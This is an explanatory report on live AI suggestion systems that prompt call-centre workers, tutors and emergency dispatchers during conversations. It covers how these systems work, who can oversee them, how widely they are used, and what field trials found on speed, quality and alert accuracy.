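# Oversight of AI systems that suggest what a human should say in live conversation

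## How a live suggestion system works and who takes part

A suggestion system is software that follows a live conversation and privately shows one participant what to say or do next. Call centres use it under the trade name "agent assist", and clinics, classrooms and emergency lines use similar software. The speaker is the worker who sees the suggestions. The listener is the customer, patient, pupil or caller, who hears or reads only what the speaker passes on.

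In an imaginary refund call, a customer tells an online shop that a lamp arrived fifteen days ago, she does not like it, and she wants her money back. The speaker at the shop cannot remember the rule for goods that work. A few seconds after she stops talking, a card appears on his screen with a draft answer: the shop refunds unused goods within thirty days of delivery, and the money reaches the customer's bank in five working days. He reads it out nearly word for word, she thanks him, and the call ends.

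The call would have sounded the same to her if the thirty days had been wrong. Whether the speaker would have noticed depends largely on which step caused the mistake, because at some steps he has his own evidence to check the card against and at others he has almost none.

### From the customer's words to the card

*Enterprise Sales Copilot* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of a system that Salesforce's research group built for insurance sales calls. The system is a demonstration, but commercial systems follow much the same order.

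On a phone call, the software must first turn speech into text, a step that chat doesn't need. A speech recogniser produces a provisional transcript, revises it as more sound arrives, and passes only the final version to the next stage. Accents, dialects and numbers can cause errors. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 workers at a power company's call centre in southern China. The workers said the recogniser often failed on strong accents and on Cantonese, confused words that sound alike, and split phone numbers into fragments, so they had to type the numbers in by hand. One worker said that on calls of more than half an hour, the transcript might stop after the first ten or fifteen minutes. Because the study covers one product at one site, it shows what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

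In the refund call, the system might transcribe "fifteen days" as "fifty". Every later stage would then work correctly on the wrong number, and the suggestion on the card would be to refuse the refund. The speaker heard the customer say "fifteen", so this is the kind of mistake he is best placed to catch, provided he was listening and not reading. Workers sometimes read instead. One of Qin and colleagues' interviewees, whose headset was broken, got through a call by following the transcript alone.

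Next the software has to work out what the customer wants. In the Salesforce system, a language model checks the last sixty seconds of transcript for a product question, writes the question out, and adds a category and a confidence score. The rewriting matters because people rarely speak in searchable sentences. *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), a case study by the vendor Minerva CQ of its own product, gives the example of a customer who says she wants to get a travel plan. The software turns this into questions the speaker can click on, such as which travel offers are available. This step can lose important details. If the lamp's buyer mentioned two minutes earlier that she had already used it, a sixty-second window no longer includes the fact her case depends on. Minerva CQ's product keeps a running summary of the call to reduce this problem.

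Qiu and colleagues report that their system detected all 20 questions in a test. All 20 were product questions that the researchers had written, so the test could not measure how often the system mistakes small talk for a question.

The software then searches frequently asked questions, policy documents, price tables and, in many products, the customer's own record. In this design, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, the language model composes its answer from the retrieved documents instead of relying on what it learned in training, so the answer can be no more current than those documents. Carter (2026), in *Agent Assist Safety*, a trade-press article, describes a policy update that takes effect on a Monday while the document behind the suggestions changes only on the Friday. Carter presents this as a typical pattern but gives no measurements. If the shop cut its refund period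 from thirty days to fourteen on that Monday, the system would keep suggesting thirty until Friday. The speaker could not catch the error by listening to the customer or by opening the source, which would still show the old rule. He would catch it only if he remembered the announcement.

Some deployers also let software write the documents. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) describes a system that extracts questions and answers from past calls and compares them with the company's knowledge base. The system adds new entries automatically or sends them to a human knowledge manager for review. Without this review, a wrong answer that a speaker gave on one call could become a source for later suggestions. Four in ten US contact centres use AI to update their knowledge base, according to ContactBabel's *The Inner Circle Guide to AI-Enabled Agent Assistance* (2026), a vendor-sponsored survey report.

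A language model drafts the reply from the question and the search results. Salesforce's researchers instruct theirs to write two to four sentences, include specific numbers and note any gaps in the information. A model can still fill a gap with something plausible. For example, the refund document might mention the thirty days but not how long the bank takes, and the model might have made up the five working days. A source link on the card would then support only half of the answer but make the other half look supported too. To find the invented figure, the speaker would have to open the document and check for it while the customer waits.

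The confidence score on the card may be less useful than it looks. In Qiu and colleagues' account of the pipeline, the score comes from the question-detection stage, so a high score would reflect confidence that the customer asked a question, not that the answer is right. Their summary of results covers speed and detection but gives no figure for correct answers.

A live suggestion system can also fail by being too slow. The Salesforce system took 2.8 seconds on average: 0.7 to detect the question, 0.8 to search and 1.3 to draft. Those figures exclude transcription, for which *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports a median delay of roughly a third to half a second. Searches over larger document collections take longer. Agrawal and colleagues report five to nine seconds for a document search in their deployed product, compared with under half a second when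 the software reuses a stored answer to a common question. Nine seconds is a long silence on the telephone, and a speaker who fills it with his own answer may then see a card that contradicts him. He then has to choose between correcting himself and letting it go.

How a worker uses a suggestion that arrives in time depends on the channel. In its guide for Webex users, Cisco lets workers copy or edit a suggestion in a chat and tells them to put it in their own words on a call. In both cases, it makes them responsible for verifying the information before they share it. Editing can also be slow. A team leader at a Chinese call centre complained that trimming the software's draft call records could take longer than typing them from scratch.

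Finally, the system keeps a log. In a chat, it can compare the suggestion with the message that was sent. On a call, it has only the suggestion and a transcript of the speaker paraphrasing it, so anyone checking the log has to infer whether the speaker used the suggestion. If the log records only suggestions, it omits what the customer heard.

### Wording, hints and alerts

The refund card contained full wording, ready to send or read aloud. A more limited system would have shown a hint, such as the title of the refund policy with a link, and left the speaker to read the policy and compose the answer. An alert signals that the caller sounds angry, that the speaker is talking too fast, or that he has not yet read out a legally required statement.

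The person checking has a different task with each of these forms. He can pass on full wording without understanding it. A hint makes him do some of the reasoning, which takes longer but means he has at least seen the rule. An alert usually concerns something he can judge for himself, and people readily dismiss alerts that prove unreliable. The workers Qin and colleagues interviewed said the software inferred a customer's mood from volume alone and flagged people who were merely loud, so most of the workers ignored it. Such alerts were in use before the current generation of language models took over the drafting. In a 2023 statement to the US Senate on behalf of a call-centre workers' union, Salaam listed several products that, according to their makers, measure a worker's tone of voice and speaking pace during the call.

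Suggestions that take the same form can differ in how much harm they can do. Carter ranks suggestions by whether they inform, recommend or commit. A card with the opening hours informs, a card that says "This qualifies for a refund" recommends, and a button that issues the refund commits the company's money. Carter argues that most products present all three in the same style of card, so the speaker can't tell from the screen which suggestions to check more carefully.

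### The parties and what each can see

The deployer is the organisation that employs or contracts the speaker and has chosen to use the system. In the refund call, the deployer is the shop, which also writes the policies that the software searches. The vendor builds and sells the suggestion system, often on top of a language model trained by another company, the model developer. The Salesforce demonstration uses speech recognition from an outside supplier, and changing a setting switches it between language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A speaker would have no obvious way to tell that the model had changed.

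| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The conversation, the card, often a link to its source | What the search missed, or why the model chose these words |
| Listener | What the speaker says or writes | The card, its source, or that there is a card |
| Deployer | Recordings, transcripts, logs, its own policies, later complaints | What the speaker was thinking, or how the model works inside |
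| Vendor | The software's design and, where the contract allows, its logs | Whether the advice solved the customer's problem |
| Model developer | At most, the text that reaches its model | The rest of the call and what came of it |

The listener has the least information and the most at stake in the answer. ContactBabel says a caller is unlikely to realise an AI is listening, and considers this an advantage because people who do not know about the software speak naturally.

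The deployer can monitor conversations closely as they happen. In The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like*, a bank worker says that managers open the live transcript when a call runs long, and that they sometimes listen in and message the worker not to say certain things.

### Two senses of oversight

Oversight of such a system can mean that the speaker checks the AI's suggestions in the few seconds before answering. It can also mean that the organisation checks the speaker and the AI together, through logs, sampled calls, tests and complaints. Companies that promise "a human in the loop" generally mean the speaker.

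The two kinds of checking catch different mistakes, so neither can replace the other. The speaker can correct "fifty" to "fifteen" on the spot, while the shop's quality team, reading a log days later, may never notice the error. The speaker has little chance of catching the outdated refund rule, but the shop knows what day it changed the policy and can search that week's calls for the old number. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than one's own evidence warrants, also weakens the speaker's check.

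The speaker's corrections and the organisation's checks can also interfere with each other. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) points out that the assistants which suggest what call-centre workers should say also track the tone and content of their calls to monitor performance. A deployer that marks speakers down for departing from the suggestions discourages the corrections it relies on. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes two groups of workers who had both judged the AI's recommendations wrong at times. The group that was free to use its own judgement felt more control over the quality of the service. The organisation's check may also run on software that misinterprets speech. In one Korean case, The Korea Times reports, an automatic scoring system deducted points from a worker after mistaking the number 18 for a swear word.

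### How widely organisations use these systems

Official statistics do not show how many businesses use live suggestion systems, because they count AI use in general. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, with the share reaching 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly a tenth of those the Bureau approached. They find that 18% of firms use AI in some business function, and that those firms account for 32% of employment. The survey lists customer service as a function, but a firm that selects it may have a chatbot that talks to customers directly, with no employee speaking. Statistics Canada reports that 19.2% of Canadian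 businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the second quarter of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier, but the types of AI it lists include chatbots and speech recognition, not suggestion systems.

The best recent figure for suggestion systems themselves comes from ContactBabel's US survey, in which 21% of contact centres used AI assistance during calls, 72% planned to within two years and 7% had no plans. The plans are weaker evidence, because they don't commit a centre to anything and the publisher of a vendor-sponsored report has no reason to play them down. Still, 59% of the same centres already transcribed calls with AI, so a majority have the first stage of the pipeline running. *What is agent assist?* (Hu and Downie, 2024), an explainer from the vendor IBM, asserts that most call centres use some form of the technology, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%. Part of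 the gap may come from IBM's broader definition, which includes tools that only bring up answers to common questions.

Live suggestion systems are probably used in a larger share of conversations than of organisations, because large employers adopted them first. The Asia Business Daily's *Improved Customer Service Quality with AI* (2026) reports that SK Telecom, one of South Korea's three big mobile operators, runs AI-based systems at all its customer centres and gives its human workers a real-time assistant for inquiries that its bots cannot resolve.

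## Effects on speed and quality in customer service

The best evidence on live suggestions in customer service comes from three field studies of text chat. In each, a company gave the software to some workers but not others, and researchers compared the two groups. Workers with suggestions were faster in all three studies. It is much less clear whether customers got better answers, because each company judged quality differently and none of the measures shows whether the advice was right.

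### How much time suggestions save

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents who gave technical help by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers ran small businesses in the United States. The chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of which was spent diagnosing the problem. The suggestion system used a version of OpenAI's GPT that the vendor had trained further on past support chats, with the best agents' chats flagged. It drafted replies and linked to technical documents, but made no suggestions when it had too little training data on a problem.

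The company introduced the system mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Colleagues in the same team got access at different times because the company had bought a limited number of licences and only two people at the vendor taught the three-hour training session that speakers had to take first. The researchers could therefore compare how speakers' results changed after they got access with how results changed over the same months among speakers without access, adjusting for the improvement that comes with experience.

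Access to AI suggestions raised the number of problems a speaker resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%, from just under two. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter. Speakers handled about 15% more chats per hour, which is more than shorter chats alone would produce, so they were also handling more chats at once.

Managers decided who went to which training session, and they might have favoured strong or weak speakers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they used the date a speaker's team first got access, which depends less on the individual, and the estimated gain was larger. Second, they looked at a pilot in which the company had picked speakers at random, and found similar gains. The pilot gave access to only 22 people, so it is weak evidence by itself, but neither check suggests that the managers' choices caused the result.

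Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a smaller experiment, with 138 speakers and more than 250,000 conversations. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, reports that speakers with suggestions answered messages 22% faster. They also sent more messages, so their conversations were not necessarily shorter. The company gave speakers the software on different dates in 2021, until everyone had it. The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* report that a speaker's experience, workload and earlier reply speed did not significantly predict the date. But with so few speakers, the test could miss a real imbalance. Those who worked only in chat got access about 29 days earlier than those who also worked in other channels, although this gap may be due to chance.

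The largest trial, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found the smallest time savings. It involved 5,940 customer service agents on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main shopping platform, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, saw an extra box with one line naming the customer's problem and another proposing a solution. The data cover 2.56 million chats, about three quarters of them over refunds. Access to the box cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2%, or roughly three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or roughly six seconds out of nearly eight minutes.

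The design of the software explains much of the difference. Alibaba's system worked only in the opening stage of a chat, while the American system made suggestions throughout. Much of the rest of a Taobao chat involves work that draft replies can't speed up, such as getting a seller to approve a refund. The Alibaba speakers who had suggestions also usually didn't use them.

### Having suggestions and using them

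Speakers with access to suggestions at Alibaba used one in 21.5% of their chats, usually by sending it unedited with one click. About 18% of these speakers never used one. The 1.1% saving is an average over everyone with access, so it estimates the effect of turning suggestions on for everybody. Their effect in the conversations of people who use them is harder to measure, because speakers choose whether to use them. The heavier users tended to have lower ratings and longer chats before the trial began, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would mostly compare weaker speakers with stronger ones.

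The American study has this difficulty. Its speakers adopted 38% of suggestions on average, counting those they retyped in very similar words. Alibaba counted chats instead of suggestions, and only text that speakers sent or copied from the box, so the two adoption rates aren't comparable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided speakers into fifths by how much they adopted in their first month. Productivity rose about 10% in the fifth that adopted least and close to 25% in the fifth that adopted most.

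Following the suggestions may not have caused the extra gain among heavy adopters, so the gain does not show that a deployer should press everyone to follow them more. People who take readily to a new tool may be improving for other reasons. Heavy adopters may also be the speakers whose chats suited the suggestions best, in which case pushing the others to follow them would not bring the same benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both possibilities, but reply that speakers who were reluctant at first adopted more as the months went by, as one would expect if they were finding the suggestions useful. This argument is weak, because the most skilled speakers also adopted more while the quality of their conversations slipped slightly. Rising adoption shows that speakers find the suggestions worth using, perhaps because they save effort, but it does not show that listeners benefit.

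Ni and colleagues avoid this problem by using the random assignment. Access raised the share of chats in which a speaker used a suggestion by 25.4 percentage points and cut identification time by 8.2%. If the whole reduction came from chats in which suggestions were used, then going from never using them to always using them would cut identification time by about 32% (8.2 divided by 0.254). By the same calculation, a rise of 0.04 points in customer ratings, on a five-point scale, becomes 0.18. These estimates apply to speakers who used suggestions because the company gave them access. They also extrapolate to an extreme case, since only about 6% of speakers with access used a suggestion in every chat.

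The calculation assumes that access affects results only through use. The researchers tested this on speakers who had access but never used a suggestion, and found no significant change in their results. The assumption is less certain for everyone else. A speaker who reads the suggested diagnosis, agrees with it and types an answer in her own words counts as not having used it, and so does one who reads it, spots a mistake and rejects it. If reading alone helps, the calculation attributes that benefit to the chats with copied text and overstates the effect of use. Estimating the effect of access doesn't require this assumption, so that figure is safer to quote. The measure of use is also limited for studying oversight, because it puts a speaker who carefully checked a suggestion and rejected it in the same category as one who never looked.

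### Satisfied listeners and solved problems

When Alibaba's customer service agents had AI suggestions, average customer ratings rose slightly, and the share of rated chats with one or two stars fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, but agents' access to suggestions did not change how likely customers were to leave a rating, so the improvement probably doesn't come from a different set of customers leaving ratings.

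Suggestions had no measurable effect on repeat contacts. With or without them, almost four customers in ten came back within three days about the same problem. The estimate of the effect is precise enough to rule out a change of more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

Ni and colleagues' explanation is that the software improved the conversation but did not change the available remedies. Alibaba's rules on what a speaker may offer stayed the same throughout the trial. A speaker could recognise a refund problem sooner and explain the procedure better, but a customer whose case fell outside the rules still got nothing.

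The chat records show what customers may have liked. When speakers used suggestions, they replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages. Customers wrote shorter messages, gave more brief replies such as "okay", and sent about 0.1 fewer pictures per chat, from an average of 0.9. Ni and colleagues take this to mean that customers had less work to do. A less reassuring interpretation is that speakers were collecting less evidence. A photograph of a cracked lamp, for example, lets a speaker check a suggested diagnosis in a way that a customer's "okay" does not. Repeat contacts held steady, so there is no sign that this did harm on average.

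In the American study, by contrast, access to AI suggestions did not change customer satisfaction. The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance. Customers became more polite in their messages and asked for a supervisor less often. The studies may disagree partly because the companies counted different things.

| Study | Measure of quality | Average change with access |
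|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Share of chats resolved | Up 1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Survey of randomly chosen customers: share who would recommend the speaker, minus share who would not | No meaningful change |
| Ni and colleagues | One-to-five rating from customers who choose to leave one | Up 0.04 points |
| Ni and colleagues | Same customer returns with the same problem within three days | No change |
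| Zhang and Narayandas | Improvement in the customer's sentiment | Improved |

A wrong answer could score well on every line of this table. Suppose the online shop has cut its refund period to fourteen days, and the speaker, following an outdated card, tells the woman with the fifteen-day-old lamp that her money will arrive in five working days. She is pleased, says so, and gives five stars. The shop may well record the chat as resolved. She won't contact the shop again within three days, because the money isn't due yet. A speaker who correctly refused her the refund would probably get one star and a second, angrier contact.

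Repeat contacts give some sign that a customer's problem persists, and ratings can reflect clarity and courtesy, which matter in themselves. But the three studies didn't count wrong answers or plant wrong suggestions to see whether speakers caught them. They measured the combined output of speaker and software, which doesn't show how much checking the speaker did.

### Who gains, and whether the best speakers lose

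The gain in the American study varied widely between speakers. With suggestions, the least skilled fifth, ranked by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Less experienced speakers also gained more. Those with two months in the job and access to suggestions did as well as those with more than six months and no access.

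Zhang and Narayandas found the same thing with other measures. They estimate that a brand-new speaker would reply about 70% faster with suggestions, although this is projected from their statistical model, not measured in actual beginners. Customer sentiment improved clearly for speakers with less than about six months' experience. For the more experienced half, the estimated improvement was smaller and could have been chance.

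Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the software passes on the methods of the best workers, whose chats the vendor flagged when training it. Beginners get a good question to ask or a fix they have never seen, while experts get suggestions close to what they already do. Consistent with this, the gains were largest on fairly rare problems, where workers have had little practice.

The people with the most to gain from suggestions are therefore probably the least able to spot a bad one. A beginner benefits because she doesn't know the answer, which also means she has little to check the suggestion against. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated fifth of speakers also used suggestions more often, in 39% of chats compared with 18% for the highest-rated fifth.

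Quality may even fall for the most skilled speakers. In the American study, the top fifth had slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction once they had access. The changes at Alibaba were larger. When speakers were grouped by their customer ratings before the trial, the average rating of the bottom fifth rose by 0.81 points with access, while that of the top fifth fell by 0.28. Repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points in the top fifth and did not change significantly in any other fifth.

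Ni and colleagues think that the software disrupted how Taobao's best speakers handled several chats at once. Speakers there have between two and three chats open at a time. Help with diagnosis gets a chat started sooner, which may tempt a speaker to start another while the first customer waits. The message records fit this explanation. When top speakers used suggestions, they spent about 24% more time in other chats, and their replies slowed by 15% to 17% in the later stages, after the software had done its part. Almost all the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes of the chat ending, as one would expect from customers who felt neglected. A wrong remedy would more often take a day or two to show.

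Some of this evidence is weak. The increase in time away is only marginally significant. The researchers also report that half of the top speakers' switches were to the opening stage of another chat, but the proportion was almost the same for speakers in the third and fourth fifths, whose ratings did not fall.

The researchers considered two other explanations. One was that the top speakers had harder chats or received worse suggestions. Their mix of problem types stayed much the same, and the software's diagnosis matched the problem finally recorded about as often as it did for the bottom fifth. This is reasonable evidence against a large difference, although a problem type such as "refund" includes both easy and hard cases.

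The other explanation was that top speakers relied too heavily on poor suggestions. Ni and colleagues reject this because these speakers used suggestions much less than the bottom fifth did and expressed more scepticism about them in a later survey. But infrequent use can still be careless, and top speakers were only slightly less likely to adopt a suggestion when its diagnosis did not match the recorded problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave open a version of this explanation, suggesting that the software may distract the best speakers or lead them to accept an adequate reply when they would otherwise have written a better one.

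A more basic doubt about the Alibaba result is that chance could have produced part of it. The researchers ranked speakers on four weeks of ratings, around 40 ratings each on average. Some speakers will have landed in the top or bottom fifth by luck, so the average ratings of both groups would drift back towards the overall average even without the software. Comparing speakers with and without access within the same fifth would cancel this out. But the regressions, as the paper describes them, adjust for each speaker and each day and list no separate time trend for each fifth, so the estimates may include the drift. The raw figures give some reason to suspect this. The average rating of bottom-fifth speakers with access rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the paper attributes 0.81 to the software, although some of the rise would be expected without it.

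The rise in repeat contacts is less susceptible to this problem because the ranking used ratings. The rise is also small, and its difference between the top and bottom fifths is not statistically significant. The problem does not affect the overall averages, because they do not depend on the ranking.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same drift in their own data. Output rose among weak, middling and strong speakers, with no sign of the groups converging by chance. But this check covered problems resolved per hour, while the decline among top speakers was in resolution rates and satisfaction. They also found a similar small decline in quality among the longest-serving speakers, which is more convincing evidence because a lucky month can't put someone in that group. Together, the studies make it very likely that beginners gain most and fairly likely that experts lose a little quality,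 though the size of the loss at Alibaba is doubtful.

### Conversations in which speed doesn't help

The effect of suggestions also depended on why the customer made contact. Zhang and Narayandas found that when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, suggestions helped speakers find out why and propose alternatives, and customer sentiment improved notably. Sentiment scores don't measure whether customers who want to cancel are well served by being talked into something else. When customers complained again about the same problem, suggestions helped speakers reply faster but hardly changed sentiment. These complaints came from faults in the company's operations, such as repeated delivery problems, which a better-worded message could not fix. Repeat contacts also stayed unchanged at Alibaba, which points to the same limit.

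Suggestions could backfire when the customer had already dealt with a chatbot that failed. Other customers liked fast replies, but these customers suspected they were still talking to the bot if the human who took over replied very quickly. Slower replies were associated with better sentiment in these conversations. The experiment varied who had suggestions but did not randomize reply times, so the finding about delay is less certain than the finding that suggestions speed up replies.

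In Alibaba's trial, ratings rose on average even though every customer had gone through a chatbot before reaching a human. This is possibly because Alibaba's speakers became only slightly faster, which gave customers less reason to be suspicious. Either way, these results weaken the usual argument that a speaker doesn't have time to stop and check. A pause of a few seconds may reassure a customer who has just dealt with a chatbot.

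### Telephone calls and newer models

All three studies concern written customer service. In a chat, an agent can reread the customer's question, edit a draft and look something up while another customer is typing. On the telephone, the agent has one listener, who hears every hesitation. The disruption that Ni and colleagues describe is very unlikely to arise in the same form on the telephone, because the agent has no second conversation to switch to. The pressure to read out whatever is on the screen may well be greater.

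The most direct test on calls comes from a vendor. Agrawal and colleagues compared two groups of 50 speakers over about 40,000 service and sales calls, one group with Minerva CQ's product and one without. Average handling time was 2 minutes 55 seconds with the product and 4 minutes 43 seconds without it, a 38% reduction, and 20% of sales leads turned into enquiries with it, compared with 15% without. They also list a 4.8% improvement in bookings as a benefit, but the share of enquiries that led to a booking was 4.83% with the product and 4.61% without it. With about 22,000 enquiries, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

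The difference in handling time is too large to dismiss as noise, but it is hard to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues describe the groups as balanced but do not explain how the company assigned people to them, and they acknowledge that they did not fully remove seasonal and time-of-day effects. The pilot's figures cover handling time and sales but not resolution rate, repeat contacts or customer ratings, so a call that ended early because the speaker gave a confident wrong answer would count as a success.

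*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of calls at a European financial company, found a smaller gain. The company's software analysed recorded calls and gave the results to human trainers rather than directly to the speakers. The trainers used them in one-to-one sessions, on average every two weeks. Calls became about 10% shorter, with a larger effect for newer speakers (17%) than for experienced ones (7%), and customer satisfaction rose slightly. Newer speakers saved time mainly by keeping callers on hold for less time.

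This system is a useful comparison because its output reached speakers through a trainer, who had time to think, rather than as live suggestions. No speaker had to judge a machine's advice while a customer waited, yet the gain is close to the 8.5% cut in chat length in the American study, and beginners again benefited most. The evidence comes from about 150 speakers in five teams, only two of which got the new training, so something peculiar to those teams could have affected the result. Still, it suggests that deployers can get part of what they want from live suggestions without using them.

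Savings in chat may also have drawbacks elsewhere. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal-delivery company and found that customer service agents who worked only in chat felt better after getting AI help, while those who also worked in other channels felt worse. The researchers attribute this to the help in chat changing what agents compared the rest of their work with.

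Better evidence on calls may be coming. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered a study of a trial at a large technology company that randomly gave thousands of sales and support workers a set of AI tools, including live suggestions during calls. The trial ran for several quarters in 2024 and 2025. All the workers a given customer spoke to were in the same group, so the study should be able to follow what happened to customers over time. Its planned outcomes include customers' satisfaction, later purchases and business success. Because workers received several tools together, the trial may not show the effect of the suggestions alone. The registration lists no results yet. Aksoy and Ozguzel (2025), in *Can AI Help Remote Workers?*, registered a trial in which 250 of 500 remote call-centre workers get a tool that answers their job-related questions in real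 time, with an end date of May 2026.

The three chat studies used old models. Two used software from 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and Alibaba's used the company's Qwen models as of the start of 2024. Current models are far more capable and would probably give better help with difficult questions. They would still depend on the deployer's refund rules and documents, so there is less reason to expect a change in results that came from those rules or documents.

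Newer software also changes which conversations reach a human. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a test in text support in which software learned from logs of speakers working with its suggestions and then handled some sessions alone. The paper reports that human working time per customer fell by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. That average counts sessions the software completed alone as zero seconds, so the figure can't be compared with the 8.5% or the 1.1%. Unlike the three field studies, the test also measured whether cases reached the correct resolution, which human operators scored from 0 to 100 without knowing how a case had been handled.

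## Effects in emergency calls, tutoring, counselling and clinics

The customer-service studies could not show whether the advice that speakers passed on was right. This is easier to check in some other kinds of work. After an emergency call, a medical registry shows whether the patient's heart had stopped, and the end of a maths lesson shows whether the pupil can solve the problem. Researchers have run randomised trials of live help for speakers in both settings, and in peer counselling and primary care. In most of these trials, the help changed what speakers said or wrote. It clearly benefited the listener only in tutoring, where the evidence is a short test at the end of each lesson.

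### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise this from the caller's description and then talk the caller through chest compressions. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of what helps or hinders recognition. Breathing was the obstacle that came up most often. Between 30% and 60% of patients still gasp, and callers may describe this as snoring or weak breathing, which dispatchers can mistake for normal breathing.

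*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software meant to catch cardiac arrests that dispatchers miss. During calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service, the model used the words spoken so far to estimate, second by second, how likely a cardiac arrest was. In earlier calls, it had identified 84.1% of cardiac arrests, about ten percentage points more than the dispatchers had.

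The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. In 5,242 calls, the model's estimate crossed a set threshold, and a warning was randomly either shown on the dispatcher's main screen or hidden. Dispatchers, most of them nurses, could ignore the warning. They were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately if they accepted it.

The model was wrong in most of these calls, since 4,283 of them (82%) had no matching case in Denmark's cardiac arrest registry. Blomberg and colleagues excluded these and others, such as calls in which someone had already started resuscitation, and compared the remaining 654. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests when they saw a warning (296 of 318) and 90.5% when they didn't (304 of 336), a difference that chance could explain. They also took about as long either way. The warning appeared 83 seconds into the call on average, and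 dispatchers who saw it recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later. Those who didn't see it took about 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared.

This is weaker evidence against alerts than it looks. The researchers planned the trial to detect a ten-point improvement, because that was the gap between the model and dispatchers in the earlier calls. But the trial included only calls in which the model already suspected a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers working without the warning missed 9.5% of those, so a ten-point improvement was impossible. The published counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, and a gain of seven would mean catching most of the cases that dispatchers otherwise missed.

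The study may also have underestimated the benefit of the warnings because it randomized calls rather than dispatchers. The same dispatchers took calls with and without warnings, and as Blomberg and colleagues point out, anything a dispatcher learned from the warnings would have improved the comparison calls too.

Blomberg and colleagues explain the result mainly by dispatchers not following the alerts. The model performed as well live as it had before, catching 85.0% of cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, against 77.5% for the dispatchers. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite a correct warning on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the model needs to produce fewer false alarms.

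Following every alert would have added only 1,519 full emergency responses, an increase of 2.7%, even though 82% of the alerts were false. Dispatchers already sent the full response in nearly two thirds of the false alarms, because those calls sounded serious for other reasons. Following every alert would also have caught 54 arrests that dispatchers missed across the two groups, or one for roughly every 28 extra responses. An emergency service might well accept that trade. A dispatcher on a single call is in a different position, because she sees one warning at a time and four out of five are false.

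The trial checked the speaker's decision against a registry, which is a stricter test than rating the conversation but doesn't show whether more patients survived. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched two large medical databases up to June 2024 and found no other randomised trial of a way to improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest.

### Suggested replies for tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at FEV Tutor, a company that teaches maths by chat. The trial involved 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12) in a school district in the southern United States. For seven weeks in spring 2024, about half of the tutors, chosen at random, had an extra button in the chat window. When a tutor pressed it, the software sent the last ten messages and the lesson topic to OpenAI's GPT-4 and displayed three possible replies. Each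 reply followed a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or asking a simpler question. The tutor could edit a reply, ask for another or ignore them all.

Tutors had some time to think because they chose when to ask for suggestions. About half of the requests came while the pupil was working on a problem, when a short silence is normal. But in an early pilot, replies took more than 30 seconds, and tutors complained until the researchers fixed the delay.

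The main result comes from the "exit ticket", a brief test at the end of a lesson that pupils must pass to move on to the next topic. Tutors may not help, so the test measures what the pupil can do, not how well the tutor's messages read. Pupils passed in 62% of sessions with ordinary tutors and in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the button.

Tutors used the button in only 29% of their sessions. By the same kind of calculation as for Alibaba's customer service agents, using it raised the pass rate by about 14 percentage points. That calculation assumes that access helps only through use, which is doubtful here because a tutor who learns a good question from the button can ask it again in later sessions without using the button.

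Pupils of lower-rated tutors gained most, with pass rates rising from 56% to 65%, while pass rates for pupils of less experienced tutors rose from 61% to 68%. This fits the pattern in customer service, but the evidence is less conclusive because the difference in gains between pupils of weaker and stronger tutors is not statistically significant in Wang and colleagues' regressions.

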